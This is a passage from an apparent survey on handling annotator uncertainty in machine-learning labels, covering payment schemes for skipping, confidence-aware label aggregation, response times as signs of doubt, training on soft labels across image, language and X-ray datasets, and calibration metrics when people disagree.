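Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment scheme for forms that let annotators skip questions. The person who sets the task chooses a confidence threshold T and mixes in some questions with known answers. The annotator's pay starts at a small sum. For each of these known-answer questions, a correct answer divides the pay by T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If T is one half, each correct answer doubles the pay.

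If the annotator's chance of being right is p, answering multiplies her expected pay by p/T. She should therefore answer when p is above T and skip when it is below. With T at 0.8, an annotator who is 70 per cent sure loses an eighth of her expected pay by answering.

If there are five check questions and the most she can earn is £1, her pay starts at 33p. Someone who guesses at random between two classes gets all five right once in 32 attempts, so she averages about 3p. Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only payment rule that makes honest skipping the best policy and pays nothing to someone who gets every question she attempts wrong. In experiments with several hundred workers, the rule significantly reduced errors for the same cost or less.

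The drawback of this rule is its severity. An annotator who is right 95 per cent of the time and answers all five questions has a 23 per cent chance of earning nothing, so cautious people may skip questions that the rule is meant to make them answer. A skip also shows only that the annotator's confidence was below T.

Offering annotators a choice of payment plans can measure their confidence more finely without asking them for a number. In *Ability Grouping of Crowd Workers via Reward Discrimination* (2013), workers choose between plans that are each designed to be the most profitable for a certain range of confidence. For example, one plan might pay 6p for a correct answer and 4p for a wrong one, while another pays 8p for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The second pays better on average for anyone more than two thirds sure, so workers who choose it show that they are at least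 that confident.

### Why imprecise answers are harder to reward

Suppose the form also offers "I don't know" for an annotator who has no evidence. The payment rule must set a penalty for that answer. Under the quadratic rule, entering 0.5 guarantees a penalty of exactly 0.25. The penalty for "I don't know" must therefore be no more than 0.25, or an annotator who wants to limit her worst possible penalty will enter 0.5 instead.

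Suppose the penalty for "I don't know" is 0.24. An annotator with good but balanced evidence, who is 50 per cent sure of dog, expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying so, so she will also choose "I don't know". So will everyone whose honest probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At exactly 0.25, neither she nor an annotator with no evidence has a reason to prefer one answer to the other. No fixed penalty makes both of them strictly prefer the honest answer, because a payment can depend only on the annotator's answer and what the animal was, and both can be the same whether she is ignorant or has balanced evidence.

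Rewarding sets of classes raises a similar problem. If annotators are paid for any set that contains the right class, they do best by ticking every box. But dividing the payment by the number of ticked boxes removes any incentive to tick more than one, because the expected payment is then proportional to the average probability of the ticked classes, which can never exceed the probability of the most likely one.

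With a smaller discount, such as 12p for one class and 9p for two, an annotator choosing between cat and dog ticks both whenever she is less than 75 per cent sure which it is. This rule is workable, but the discount now affects which classes she ticks, so the set no longer simply lists those she considers possible.

### Correcting for each annotator's use of the scale

A model can learn how reliable each annotator's confidence is, as an alternative to making annotators better calibrated. With enough verified answers, this only requires counting how often the annotator is right at each confidence level. But 50 answers at the 90 per cent level would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and each level needs its own count. The dopanim annotators averaged 2,600 answers each, which is plenty, but those who labelled CIFAR-10S gave 25 each, which is too few.

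Oyama and colleagues extended Dawid and Skene's method to estimate how far workers' stated confidence can be trusted, without needing verified answers. They started with an experiment in which 100 crowd workers each chose between two names for the bird in each of ten photographs and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.455, but many were clearly overconfident or underconfident.

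The model describes each annotator with six numbers. Two of them, as in Dawid and Skene's model, are her chances of answering "dog" when the animal is a dog and when it is a cat. The other four are her chances of reporting high confidence in each combination of true class and answer. Write t for the true class, y for the answer and c for the confidence, each of them 0 or 1. The probability of everything that the annotators entered for one item is then

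Σₜ P(t) ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(yⱼ | t) · Pⱼ(cⱼ | t, yⱼ)

where j runs over the annotators. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each annotator, find the median of her confidence scores. Record scores above it as high and scores below it as low.
2. Take the share of annotators who answered "dog" as a first estimate of the probability that each item is a dog.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts, and work out each annotator's six numbers. For example, her chance of high confidence when she correctly says "dog" is the number of confident "dog" answers, weighted by the probability that each item is a dog, divided by all her "dog" answers weighted in the same way.
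4. Update the probability for each item and repeat from the third step, as in Dawid and Skene's method.

Suppose an annotator is right 70 per cent of the time on both classes. She reports high confidence on 60 per cent of her correct answers and 27 per cent of her wrong ones. If cats and dogs are equally common, the odds that a "dog" answer is right are 0.7 to 0.3. High confidence multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.27, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.84. Low confidence multiplies them by 0.40/0.73, which lowers it to 0.56. If a second annotator reports high confidence half the time whether she is right or wrong, both factors are 1 and her reported confidence doesn't change the model's estimate.

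The median split removes each annotator's general tendency to give high or low scores. An annotator who enters only 95 or 99 can still be informative, because the model records the 99s as high. But the split also hides real differences in knowledge. If an expert is rightly sure of everything, the model still records about half her answers as low.

In the bird experiment, the researchers divided the 100 workers into groups and compared four ways of combining the labels. All four were equally accurate with groups of 50, but with groups of five, the model with separate confidence figures for each worker was much more accurate than majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. Ten photographs are very few for such a comparison, and six numbers for each worker are a lot to estimate from ten answers.

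A second test used 120 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, each answered by ten workers. With all ten answers, majority voting did as well as the confidence models. With five, the best method was a simpler confidence model that assumes everyone uses confidence in the same way. Oyama and colleagues suggest this was because average confidence varied less from worker to worker than in the bird experiment. Confidence therefore helped most when items had few labels, and separate corrections for each annotator were worthwhile only when annotators used the scale differently.

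This method, like Dawid and Skene's, can fail when most annotators make the same mistake. Baba notes in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that most such methods share this weakness. If those annotators were also confident, the model will also overestimate how reliable their confidence is.

### Hesitation as evidence of doubt

Annotators also reveal doubt without being asked. Gala lists the time they spend and their interactions with the labelling program as possible proxies for confidence. These records take almost no effort to collect, and annotators don't have to rate their own confidence numerically.

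There is a good reason to expect slow answers to be doubtful ones. In a standard psychological model of two-way choices, known as the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the balance reaches a limit in favour of one answer. If v is the average strength of the evidence and a is the limit, then in suitable units

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)), average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

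When a is 1, the annotator takes an average of 0.73 units of time on a picture she gets right 90 per cent of the time, 0.94 on one she gets right 70 per cent of the time, and 1.00 on one that gives her no evidence either way. Average time therefore separates easy pictures from hard ones, but it hardly distinguishes a 70 per cent belief from a pure guess.

Caution has a much larger effect. If the same annotator doubles her limit, the harder picture takes 3.26 units instead of 0.94, and her chance of being right rises from 70 to 84 per cent. A slow answer can therefore be less reliable because the evidence was weak, or more reliable because the annotator was careful. The model leaves out the possibility that an annotator answers quickly because she has given up on a hopeless picture.

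Measurements of annotation time are similarly mixed. Herde and colleagues let a classifier choose the photographs it was least certain about. Annotators had taken almost a second longer on these, on average, than on randomly chosen ones. Most annotators usually needed 5 to 10 seconds, so the difference is noticeable but small. A few annotators were much slower than the rest on everything. In the underwater study, volunteers who worked at a medium speed drew better outlines than those who worked faster or slower.

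Many other things make an annotator slow. Some have little to do with the picture:

- Practice. On the hard dog breeds, the workers with two label boxes needed 5 minutes 39 seconds for the first 30 pictures and 3 minutes 57 for the rest.
- The form. Setting several sliders takes longer than pressing one button, whatever the annotator believes.
- The equipment. About 13 per cent of the underwater volunteers used a touchpad instead of a mouse.
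- Interruptions. The dopanim annotators worked from home and could take a break whenever they liked, so a very long time may include a cup of tea.

Comparing the time taken for each answer with the same person's usual time removes some of these effects. Twelve seconds, for example, is long for someone who normally takes six. Allowing for practice and discarding extreme times also help, but neither separates a careful second look from a doubtful one.

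Changed answers and mouse movements can also have causes other than doubt. An annotator who switches from "cat" to "dog" may have wavered, or she may have corrected a wrong button press. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues logged every point that volunteers added, moved or deleted while drawing outlines. Outlines with more edits were more precise in clearer water but not in the murkiest, so the edits in that study were a sign of effort more than of doubt.

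*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), the best-known study of such traces, repeated the labelling of ImageNet while recording annotators' mouse movements, clicks and times. People tend to click on the object they are looking for, so the clicks roughly show where it is in the picture. Training networks to predict that position along with the class made them less likely to rely on the background. The study did not use the traces to measure doubt.

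*Pi-DUAL* (2024) comes closer to using hesitation. One part of its network receives the picture, and another receives only information about the labelling, such as who the annotator was and how long she took. During training, the network learns from that information when to treat a label as a probable mistake. Afterwards, only the part that receives the picture makes predictions. Nobody has to decide in advance whether a slow answer means doubt or care, but the network can learn the difference only if the recorded information contains it.

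## What training on uncertain labels does to models

Annotators' stated doubt is informative but often badly calibrated, so researchers have to test whether a model should learn from it. They have done this by training the same network on the same items several times, changing only the labels. Most of these experiments use small images and small networks. The measure of doubt comes from the spread of many people's votes, each annotator's stated uncertainty, or the wording of hospital reports.

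### Does human uncertainty help at all?

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR-10H to test how training on uncertain labels affects models. They had 2,571 crowd workers each sort 200 pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, collecting 511,400 votes, about 51 per picture. They then trained eight kinds of image network, once on the vote shares and once on the original hard labels.

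Each network learned from 9,000 pictures. The test pictures ranged from other CIFAR-10 pictures to a set named ImageNet-Far, which consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs that match the classes only loosely. A zebra counts as a horse, for example, and an ibex as a deer. Averaged over the eight networks, the results were:

| Test pictures | Training labels | Accuracy (per cent) | Loss against the correct class |
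|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 83.5 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vote shares | 84.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Hard | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-Far | Vote shares | 51.4 | 1.8 |

Training on vote shares raised accuracy for every network on every test set, but by an average of only one or two percentage points in these two sets. The loss fell much further. A program that always gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on hard labels had a higher loss than that because they were often confident and wrong. Peterson and colleagues found that training on vote shares made networks far less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

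To find out whether any kind of softening would do, they took networks that had already learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 hard-labelled training pictures and trained them further on CIFAR-10H pictures with different labels. The figures below are the loss against the vote shares of held-out pictures, for three of the networks:

| Labels in the further training | DenseNet | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
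| Original hard labels | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hard labels with mixup | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average vote shares for the class | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Vote shares for the picture | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Votes drawn at random | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels without using any information about human doubt. It produced most of the improvement for DenseNet and hardly any for PyramidNet. Class averages, which give every picture of a cat the same soft label, beat hard labels but did worse than soft labels specific to each picture. The last two rows are almost equal, as expected, because randomly drawn votes give the same average loss as the vote shares.

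DenseNet's loss on the original hard labels was slightly higher after further training on vote shares (0.17) than after further training on hard labels (0.14). On a newer test set that other researchers had assembled to resemble CIFAR-10, training on vote shares gave the lower loss, 0.40 compared with 0.51 for hard labels.

The main experiment used little training data by the standards of 2019. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on all 50,000 pictures and it reached 93 per cent accuracy, so the benefit of richer labels might have been smaller with more pictures. The comparison is also flawed because fifty votes can correct a wrong original label, so the networks trained on vote shares had more accurate labels as well as softer ones.

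### Can a few annotators who state their doubt replace many votes?

Collins and colleagues collected CIFAR-10S to see whether asking each person for more information would reduce the number of people needed. Their 248 annotators labelled 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures, with about six people per picture. The CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed noticeably on nearly 90 per cent of these pictures. Each new annotator gave the most probable class and its probability, could add a second class and its probability, and ticked any classes they considered impossible. The instructions asked annotators to think about how 100 other workers would answer, so the probabilities don't purely reflect their own beliefs.

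If an annotator entered 70 per cent for truck and 20 per cent for automobile, the remaining 10 per cent went in equal parts to the classes that she had not ruled out. Collins and colleagues averaged the resulting soft labels over the annotators. They then trained three kinds of network on 7,000 pictures, of which 900 had labels that varied between runs. The other 6,100 kept their original hard labels. The loss below is against the CIFAR-10H vote shares of 3,000 other pictures:

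| Labels for the 900 pictures | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Random labels | 1.77 | 0.226 |
| The same probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| Shares of 51 votes | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Stated doubt of six annotators | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Labels from six annotators who stated their doubt therefore worked about as well for training as votes from 51. The difference between the last two rows is well within the margins of error, about 0.07 on the loss.

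The labels in the third row give every class 10 per cent, so they carry no information about which class a picture belongs to. They still produced about 60 per cent of the improvement in loss and almost all of the improvement in calibration. The choice of pictures did carry human information, because earlier votes had identified most of these 900 pictures as hard. Giving them flat labels trains the network to make less confident predictions on similar pictures. Much of the benefit seems to come from not labelling hard pictures with certainty, and less from the exact probabilities.

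Six full answers required fewer people than 51 votes but took more time. A full answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote took 1.8 seconds, so six full answers take 192 seconds per picture and 51 votes take about 92. Collins and colleagues also tried using just the most probable class and its probability, which raised the loss only from 1.28 to 1.32. They estimate that six such answers would take 77 seconds, but this assumes that each of the five parts of the form takes equally long, which nobody measured.

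When each picture had only one annotator, training on the annotator's stated doubt had a clearer advantage over training on a single vote. When an attack changed the pixels slightly to mislead the network, its loss against the CIFAR-10H labels was 12.6 after training on stated doubt and 19.2 after training on votes. But in the time one person takes to state her doubt, others could cast about 18 votes. The method therefore suits projects that need scarce experts, such as radiologists, better than projects that can hire a crowd.

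### Is the gain only corrected labels?

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio test whether soft labels help merely because several people have checked each item. If so, a project could get the same benefit by storing the new majority vote as a hard label. They recruited 480 annotators to relabel about 5,500 pictures of handwritten digits. About 3,000 came from MNIST, a standard collection, and the rest from Ambiguous-MNIST, in which one program blends pairs of digits and another supplies a probability for each digit as the label.

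Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a picture showed each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each picture. Their majority label differed from the original label on about 3 per cent of the MNIST pictures and 33 per cent of the Ambiguous-MNIST ones.

Each network then trained on the original labels, on the new majority as a hard label, and on the annotators' soft labels. The change from the first to the second measures the effect of correcting labels, and the change from the second to the third measures the effect of softness. For LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, the results on pictures where annotators' answers differed were:

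| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST divergence | Ambiguous-MNIST accuracy | Ambiguous-MNIST divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9 | 2.21 | 56.3 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7 | 1.66 | 60.7 | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 76.6 | 0.67 | 65.1 | 0.48 |

Accuracy, in per cent, is agreement with the new majority. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's prediction from the annotators' soft label.

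On the disputed MNIST pictures, correcting the labels did not improve accuracy, but making them soft added 2.9 percentage points. On Ambiguous-MNIST, each change added 4.4 points. Correction helped most on the Ambiguous-MNIST pictures where all the annotators agreed. It added 14.8 points there because many of the program's labels were clearly wrong to a person, and soft labels added another 4.0. The share of an accuracy gain that comes from correction therefore depends mainly on how bad the original labels were. The original CIFAR-10 labels are fairly good, so correction probably explains only part of what Peterson and colleagues found.

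Soft labels had a much larger effect on divergence, which fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on the disputed MNIST pictures. Where annotators agreed, divergence did not improve (0.175 with majority labels and 0.181 with soft ones), which is consistent with the variance argument. LeNet's confidence also followed human doubt more closely after training on soft labels. Its correlation with the share of annotators who had marked a picture "unsure" was −0.70, compared with −0.47 after training on majority votes.

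The accuracy gain comes from few pictures. The MNIST test set has 457, of which about 180 are disputed, so a gain of 2.9 points is about five more correct answers per run. Pavlovic and colleagues repeated each run six times with different random starting points, but always on the same test pictures. Soft labels raised the accuracy of their two simpler networks on the disputed pictures by 4.9 and 0.9 points. The researchers also warn that digits are a poor guide to natural photographs, medical images or text. The fall in divergence is far too large to be a chance result of the small test set, although it partly reflects the soft-label networks' training on the same type of answer that the test uses.

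After LeNet was trained on the program's own soft labels for Ambiguous-MNIST, it matched those labels on 88 per cent of disputed pictures but matched the human majority on only 56 per cent. A machine-generated soft label can be wrong about which digits people confuse, and a network trained on it learns the mistake.

### Does the degree of doubt matter?

Annotators could mark which classes they think are possible instead of estimating probabilities. This would give much less information, but if it were enough for training, projects could replace sliders and percentages with tick boxes.

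Pavlovic and colleagues turned the answers into soft labels in two ways, counting "unsure" as either half a "yes" or a full "yes". On the disputed MNIST pictures, LeNet had a divergence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 77.2 per cent when trained with the full weight, compared with 0.67 and 76.6 per cent with the half weight. Results on Ambiguous-MNIST were just as close. The reference labels all used the half weight, which should have favoured the model trained with it.

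This looks like evidence that degree is unimportant, but the two versions barely differ. Both rescale each annotator's marks to sum to one:

| Annotator's answer | Label with "unsure" as a half | Label with "unsure" as one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 7, unsure about 1 | 0.67 for 7, 0.33 for 1 | 0.5 for each |
| Unsure about 7 and about 1 | 0.5 for each | 0.5 for each |
| Unsure about 7, no to everything else | 1 for 7 | 1 for 7 |
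| Yes to 7, no to everything else | 1 for 7 | 1 for 7 |

The weight makes a difference only when an annotator combines "yes" and "unsure". In the third row, the rescaling turns an annotator's explicit doubt into the same hard label she would have given if she had been certain. The entropies of the two versions correlate at 0.999 across the MNIST pictures. Annotators' response times provided a finer measure of doubt, since they correlated with the share who were unsure (0.40 on MNIST and 0.49 on Ambiguous-MNIST), but the training labels did not use them.

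Collins and colleagues offer a better test. They took the two classes that each annotator had named and ignored her probabilities, giving each class half the weight. They compared this with labels that kept the probabilities:

| Information in the label | Estimated time for six annotators | Loss against CIFAR-10H | Loss against CIFAR-10S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most probable classes | 77 seconds | 1.300 ± 0.06 | 2.448 ± 0.15 |
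| The same, with probabilities | 154 seconds | 1.287 ± 0.10 | 2.437 ± 0.16 |
| The same, with impossible classes ruled out | 192 seconds | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 2.355 ± 0.14 |

The figures give little support to their conclusion that the probabilities provide a useful signal. Adding probabilities lowered the loss by about 1 per cent in the first column of losses and by less in the second, differences far inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals, and it doubled the estimated time. The larger improvement in the last column came from ruling out impossible classes rather than from the probabilities, and those intervals overlap as well.

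Degrees of confidence may still be useful despite the overlapping intervals, because both experiments pooled about six annotators per picture, and pooling recreates degrees from cruder answers. If six people each name two classes and all six include "dog" but only three include "cat", the average already leans towards dog. When a single annotator names two classes, the label is split evenly between them, so her probabilities should help more, but neither experiment tested that case. The 9-point gain in dopanim from using sliders with one answer per photograph is consistent with this, but that experiment did not separate the effect of the slider values from that of the choice of species.

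On present evidence, a project with several annotators per item loses little by letting them tick every class they consider possible. This is encouraging for the candidate sets and credal labels described earlier.

### How many annotators a language task needs

Language inference is a harder test than digit recognition because readers often disagree for good reasons. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli used the 3,113 sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, each with 100 annotators' votes on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model with 86 million parameters that had already been trained on the task using hard labels from other data.

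Soft labels barely changed the model's accuracy, which was 77.8 per cent compared with 76.9 for majority labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. They reduced the divergence between its predictions and annotators' votes from 0.226 to 0.136. They also raised the correlation, across sentence pairs, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the votes from 0.49 to 0.64. Kohli calls this the entropy correlation, and it is high when the model's predictions are less certain on the pairs that annotators disagree about more.

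Label smoothing costs nothing, so Kohli tried five strengths of it. The best brought the divergence down to 0.175, but none raised the entropy correlation above 0.49. That makes sense, because smoothing softens every label equally. The divergence for clear and disputed pairs shows the trade-off:

| Training labels | Clearest third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
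| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy label smoothing did better than people's real votes on the most disputed third of the examples, where answers come close to an even split, but much worse on the clearest third.

Kohli then made soft labels from random subsets of the 100 votes. The percentages are shares of the improvement that all 100 votes produced:

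| Votes per sentence pair | Improvement in divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes per item are enough to make the model's probabilities roughly match people's, but identifying which items are ambiguous takes more. Suppose readers split 70 to 30 on a sentence pair. Three of them will all agree 37 per cent of the time, so the pair will often look clear, while ten will all agree only 3 per cent of the time. The correlation with the entropy of all 100 votes is 0.44 for the entropy of three votes and 0.85 for that of twenty.

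Some of the advantage of soft labels could come from testing a model on votes from the same people whose votes it trained on. Kohli checked this by training on 80 annotators and testing against the other 20. Soft labels kept their advantage, with an entropy correlation of 0.58 against 0.42 for the best smoothing. The pattern also appeared on a collection of conversations rated as safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90 per cent of the improvement in divergence and 62 per cent of that in entropy correlation.

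Kohli expects the thresholds of ten and twenty votes to change with the task and the number of classes. The experiment also used all 100 votes for each pair in a separate set of 467 to decide when to stop training. A project that collected only ten votes per item would not have 100 votes to use for this decision, and might do somewhat worse.

### More labels or more items

Kohli kept the sentence pairs fixed, but real projects have to choose between labelling more items and labelling the same items more often. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) examined that choice on ten image datasets, including plankton, pigs' tails and injured turkeys.

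With one label on every training picture, the median accuracy across the study's experiments was about 69 per cent. Collecting up to ten labels per picture raised it to only about 72 per cent. The study also compared ways of spending a fixed labelling budget, such as one label on every picture or ten labels on a tenth of them, using a method that trains on a network's own guesses for the unlabelled pictures. Accuracy was best when the labels covered more pictures. When the method learned from soft labels, however, the divergence was lower with five labels on a fifth of the pictures or ten on a tenth. A project that needs only the most likely class should therefore usually label more items, while one that needs good probabilities has a reason to collect more labels on fewer items.

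In the same experiments, DivideMix, the noise-correction method that did well on CIFAR-10N, reduced the average divergence by 0.17 when each picture had one label. With ten labels per picture, it increased the divergence by 0.31 compared with training on the vote shares. The method accepts only hard labels and treats unusual ones as mistakes, so it discards the extra information about disagreement that ten annotators provide. Schmarje and colleagues ran all the methods with standard settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap.

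### Whether to train on disputed wildlife photographs

Ecologists often use camera traps, which take a photograph when an animal passes. Volunteers identify the species, and researchers commonly keep a photograph only if enough volunteers agree. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) tested how strict that rule should be, using photographs from Kenya, each classified by twelve volunteers.

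They built three training sets with 700 pictures for each of 17 species. The first included a picture only if all twelve volunteers agreed, the second required at least 90 per cent agreement, and the third 66 per cent, or eight of the twelve. An expert had labelled the 10,260 test pictures, so the test did not depend on the volunteers' opinions.

The loosest rule gave the best results overall, and its advantage was greatest on pictures the volunteers had disagreed about. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it was slightly better even on easy pictures. The looser sets must have contained more wrong labels, but they also included pictures of animals that were distant, badly lit or half out of the frame. Requiring strict agreement removes such pictures from training, as does letting annotators skip hard items.

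Duplicate pictures probably inflate the result for some species. The strict rule left fewer than 700 pictures for each of five species, so the researchers duplicated some to reach that number. The helmeted guineafowl, which gained most from the looser rule, had only 351 distinct pictures in the strict set and 700 in the loose one. Some of its gain may therefore come simply from having more distinct pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because buffalo also gained clearly and needed no duplicates.

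Hockerts and colleagues trained some networks first on photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania, with a threshold of either 66 or 100 per cent agreement, and then on the Kenyan photographs. The choice of threshold made no consistent difference to the networks' final accuracy, so looser agreement did not help them adapt to a new place. The experiment did not test soft labels, because every accepted picture received a hard label, whether eight or all twelve volunteers had agreed. It does show that keeping doubtful items can be worthwhile even when a project cannot record the doubt.

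### What to do with an uncertain X-ray label

Medical datasets often take their labels from doctors' written reports, which express doubt in phrases such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released 224,316 chest X-rays with labels taken from such reports. A program with hand-written rules searched each report for 14 findings and marked them positive, negative or uncertain. Uncertain labels were common. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, they made up 12.8 per cent of the training labels, almost twice as many as positive labels.

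The researchers tried five treatments of an uncertain label:

- Ignore it, while still learning from the other findings in the same X-ray.
- Count it as negative.
- Count it as positive.
- Train a network without the uncertain labels, then replace each of them with that network's own probability.
- Treat "uncertain" as a third class, and compare only the positive and negative probabilities when making a prediction.

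They scored each treatment by AUC on 200 X-rays that three radiologists had labelled:

| Treatment | Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Fluid in the lung | Fluid around the lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Network's probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
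| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No single way of handling uncertain labels was best for all five findings. For each finding, Irvin and colleagues tested whether the best method was significantly better than the worst, and it was for two. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive beat counting them as negative. For an enlarged heart, treating them as a third class beat ignoring them. The differences for the other three findings could be due to chance.

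The wording of the reports may explain why the best way to handle uncertain labels varied. Radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" seem to have meant that it was likely, so a positive label was usually right. Many uncertain labels for an enlarged heart came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and ignoring them removed the hardest examples. Others came from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which means that the heart has not changed but doesn't indicate its size. The radiologist may have been certain in those cases even though the report was ambiguous.

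Another common phrase was "atelectasis versus consolidation". This is an imprecise label, but the program recorded it as two separate uncertain labels, without recording that they were alternatives. When radiologists reviewed such cases, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. This fits the table, where counting uncertain labels as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation.

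In principle, the right soft label for an uncertain finding is the share of such cases that turn out to be positive. Estimating that share requires verified examples, and a set of 200 X-rays would be expected to include only about 26 with an uncertain label for consolidation. None of the five treatments used a fixed soft label like this. AUC would also have been a poor way to judge one, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Later work such as *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) kept the same five findings and still used AUC.

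The five treatments are still in use, sometimes in altered form. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the first as dropping every record that has an uncertain label for any finding. This discards far more than the original version, including the same X-ray's confident labels for other findings.

The radiologists who labelled the 200 X-rays for this comparison could also record doubt, marking each finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. Irvin and colleagues counted the first two answers as positive and the last two as negative, and took a majority vote.

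## Testing models when the reference labels are themselves in doubt

Most tests, like CheXpert's, compare each prediction with a reference label that names one class, even when the people who supplied it disagreed.

Suppose a test contains many blurred photographs on which six annotators in ten say "dog" and four say "cat", so the reference label is always "dog". Three models give all these photographs the same probabilities. The gap in the table is the difference between a model's confidence in the class it chooses and how often that choice matches the reference:

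| Probability given to dog | Accuracy against the majority label | Gap against the majority label | Gap against individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The model in the top row reproduces the split in the annotators' answers exactly. Judged against the majority label, it is always right but gives that label a probability of only 60 per cent, so it looks badly underconfident, while the model that gives it 99 per cent looks almost perfect. The model in the bottom row gives cat the higher probability and is marked wrong every time, although four in ten annotators also chose cat.

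Disputed items also narrow the gap between an expert's score and a random guesser's. If annotators split 60 to 40 on each item, an expert who answers as they do will match the majority label about 60 per cent of the time, and a coin toss will match it about 50 per cent of the time. If they split 95 to 5, the expert will score about 95 per cent and the coin toss still about 50. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that experts can score highly only when the reference answers are nearly certain, and may do no better than random labellers when the answers are very uncertain. A low score on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks skill.

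### Calibration where people disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested the situation in the top row of the table on real data. They used about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes. The makers of ChaosNLI had picked these pairs because at most three of five earlier annotators agreed on them. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained on the task, with an artificial classifier that simply outputs the vote shares:

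| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Share of items with all classes in the right order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average difference in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The classifier whose predicted probabilities equal the annotators' vote shares is the worst calibrated of the three by the usual measure. Its top class always matches the majority vote, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is 0.75, which gives a calibration error of 0.25.

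The last three rows are the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. If f(x) is the model's prediction for an item and π(x) the vote shares, the entropy difference is H(f(x)) − H(π(x)), averaged without its sign. It is zero when the model is as undecided as the annotators, even if it hesitates between the wrong classes. The ranking measure checks the order of the classes and ignores the size of the probabilities. The strictest measure is the total variation distance,

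DistCE(x) = ½ Σₖ |fₖ(x) − πₖ(x)|

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error by almost four fifths but hardly changed the distance between its predictions and the annotators' votes. It left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the votes almost perfectly.

These measures need many votes per item, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the true split is 60 to 40 and a model outputs exactly 0.6. With 100 votes, the measured distance still averages about 0.04 by chance. The average rises to 0.09 with 20 votes and 0.17 with five, which is not far below RoBERTa's 0.22.

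With a single vote, the distance even favours an overconfident model over an honest one, because it becomes one minus the probability of the class that the annotator chose. This is the same linear penalty that gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. The honest model then has an average distance of 0.48, which is worse than the 0.40 of a model that gives dog a probability of 1. The measure is a proper scoring rule, as Baan and colleagues call it, only when the vote shares are close to exact.

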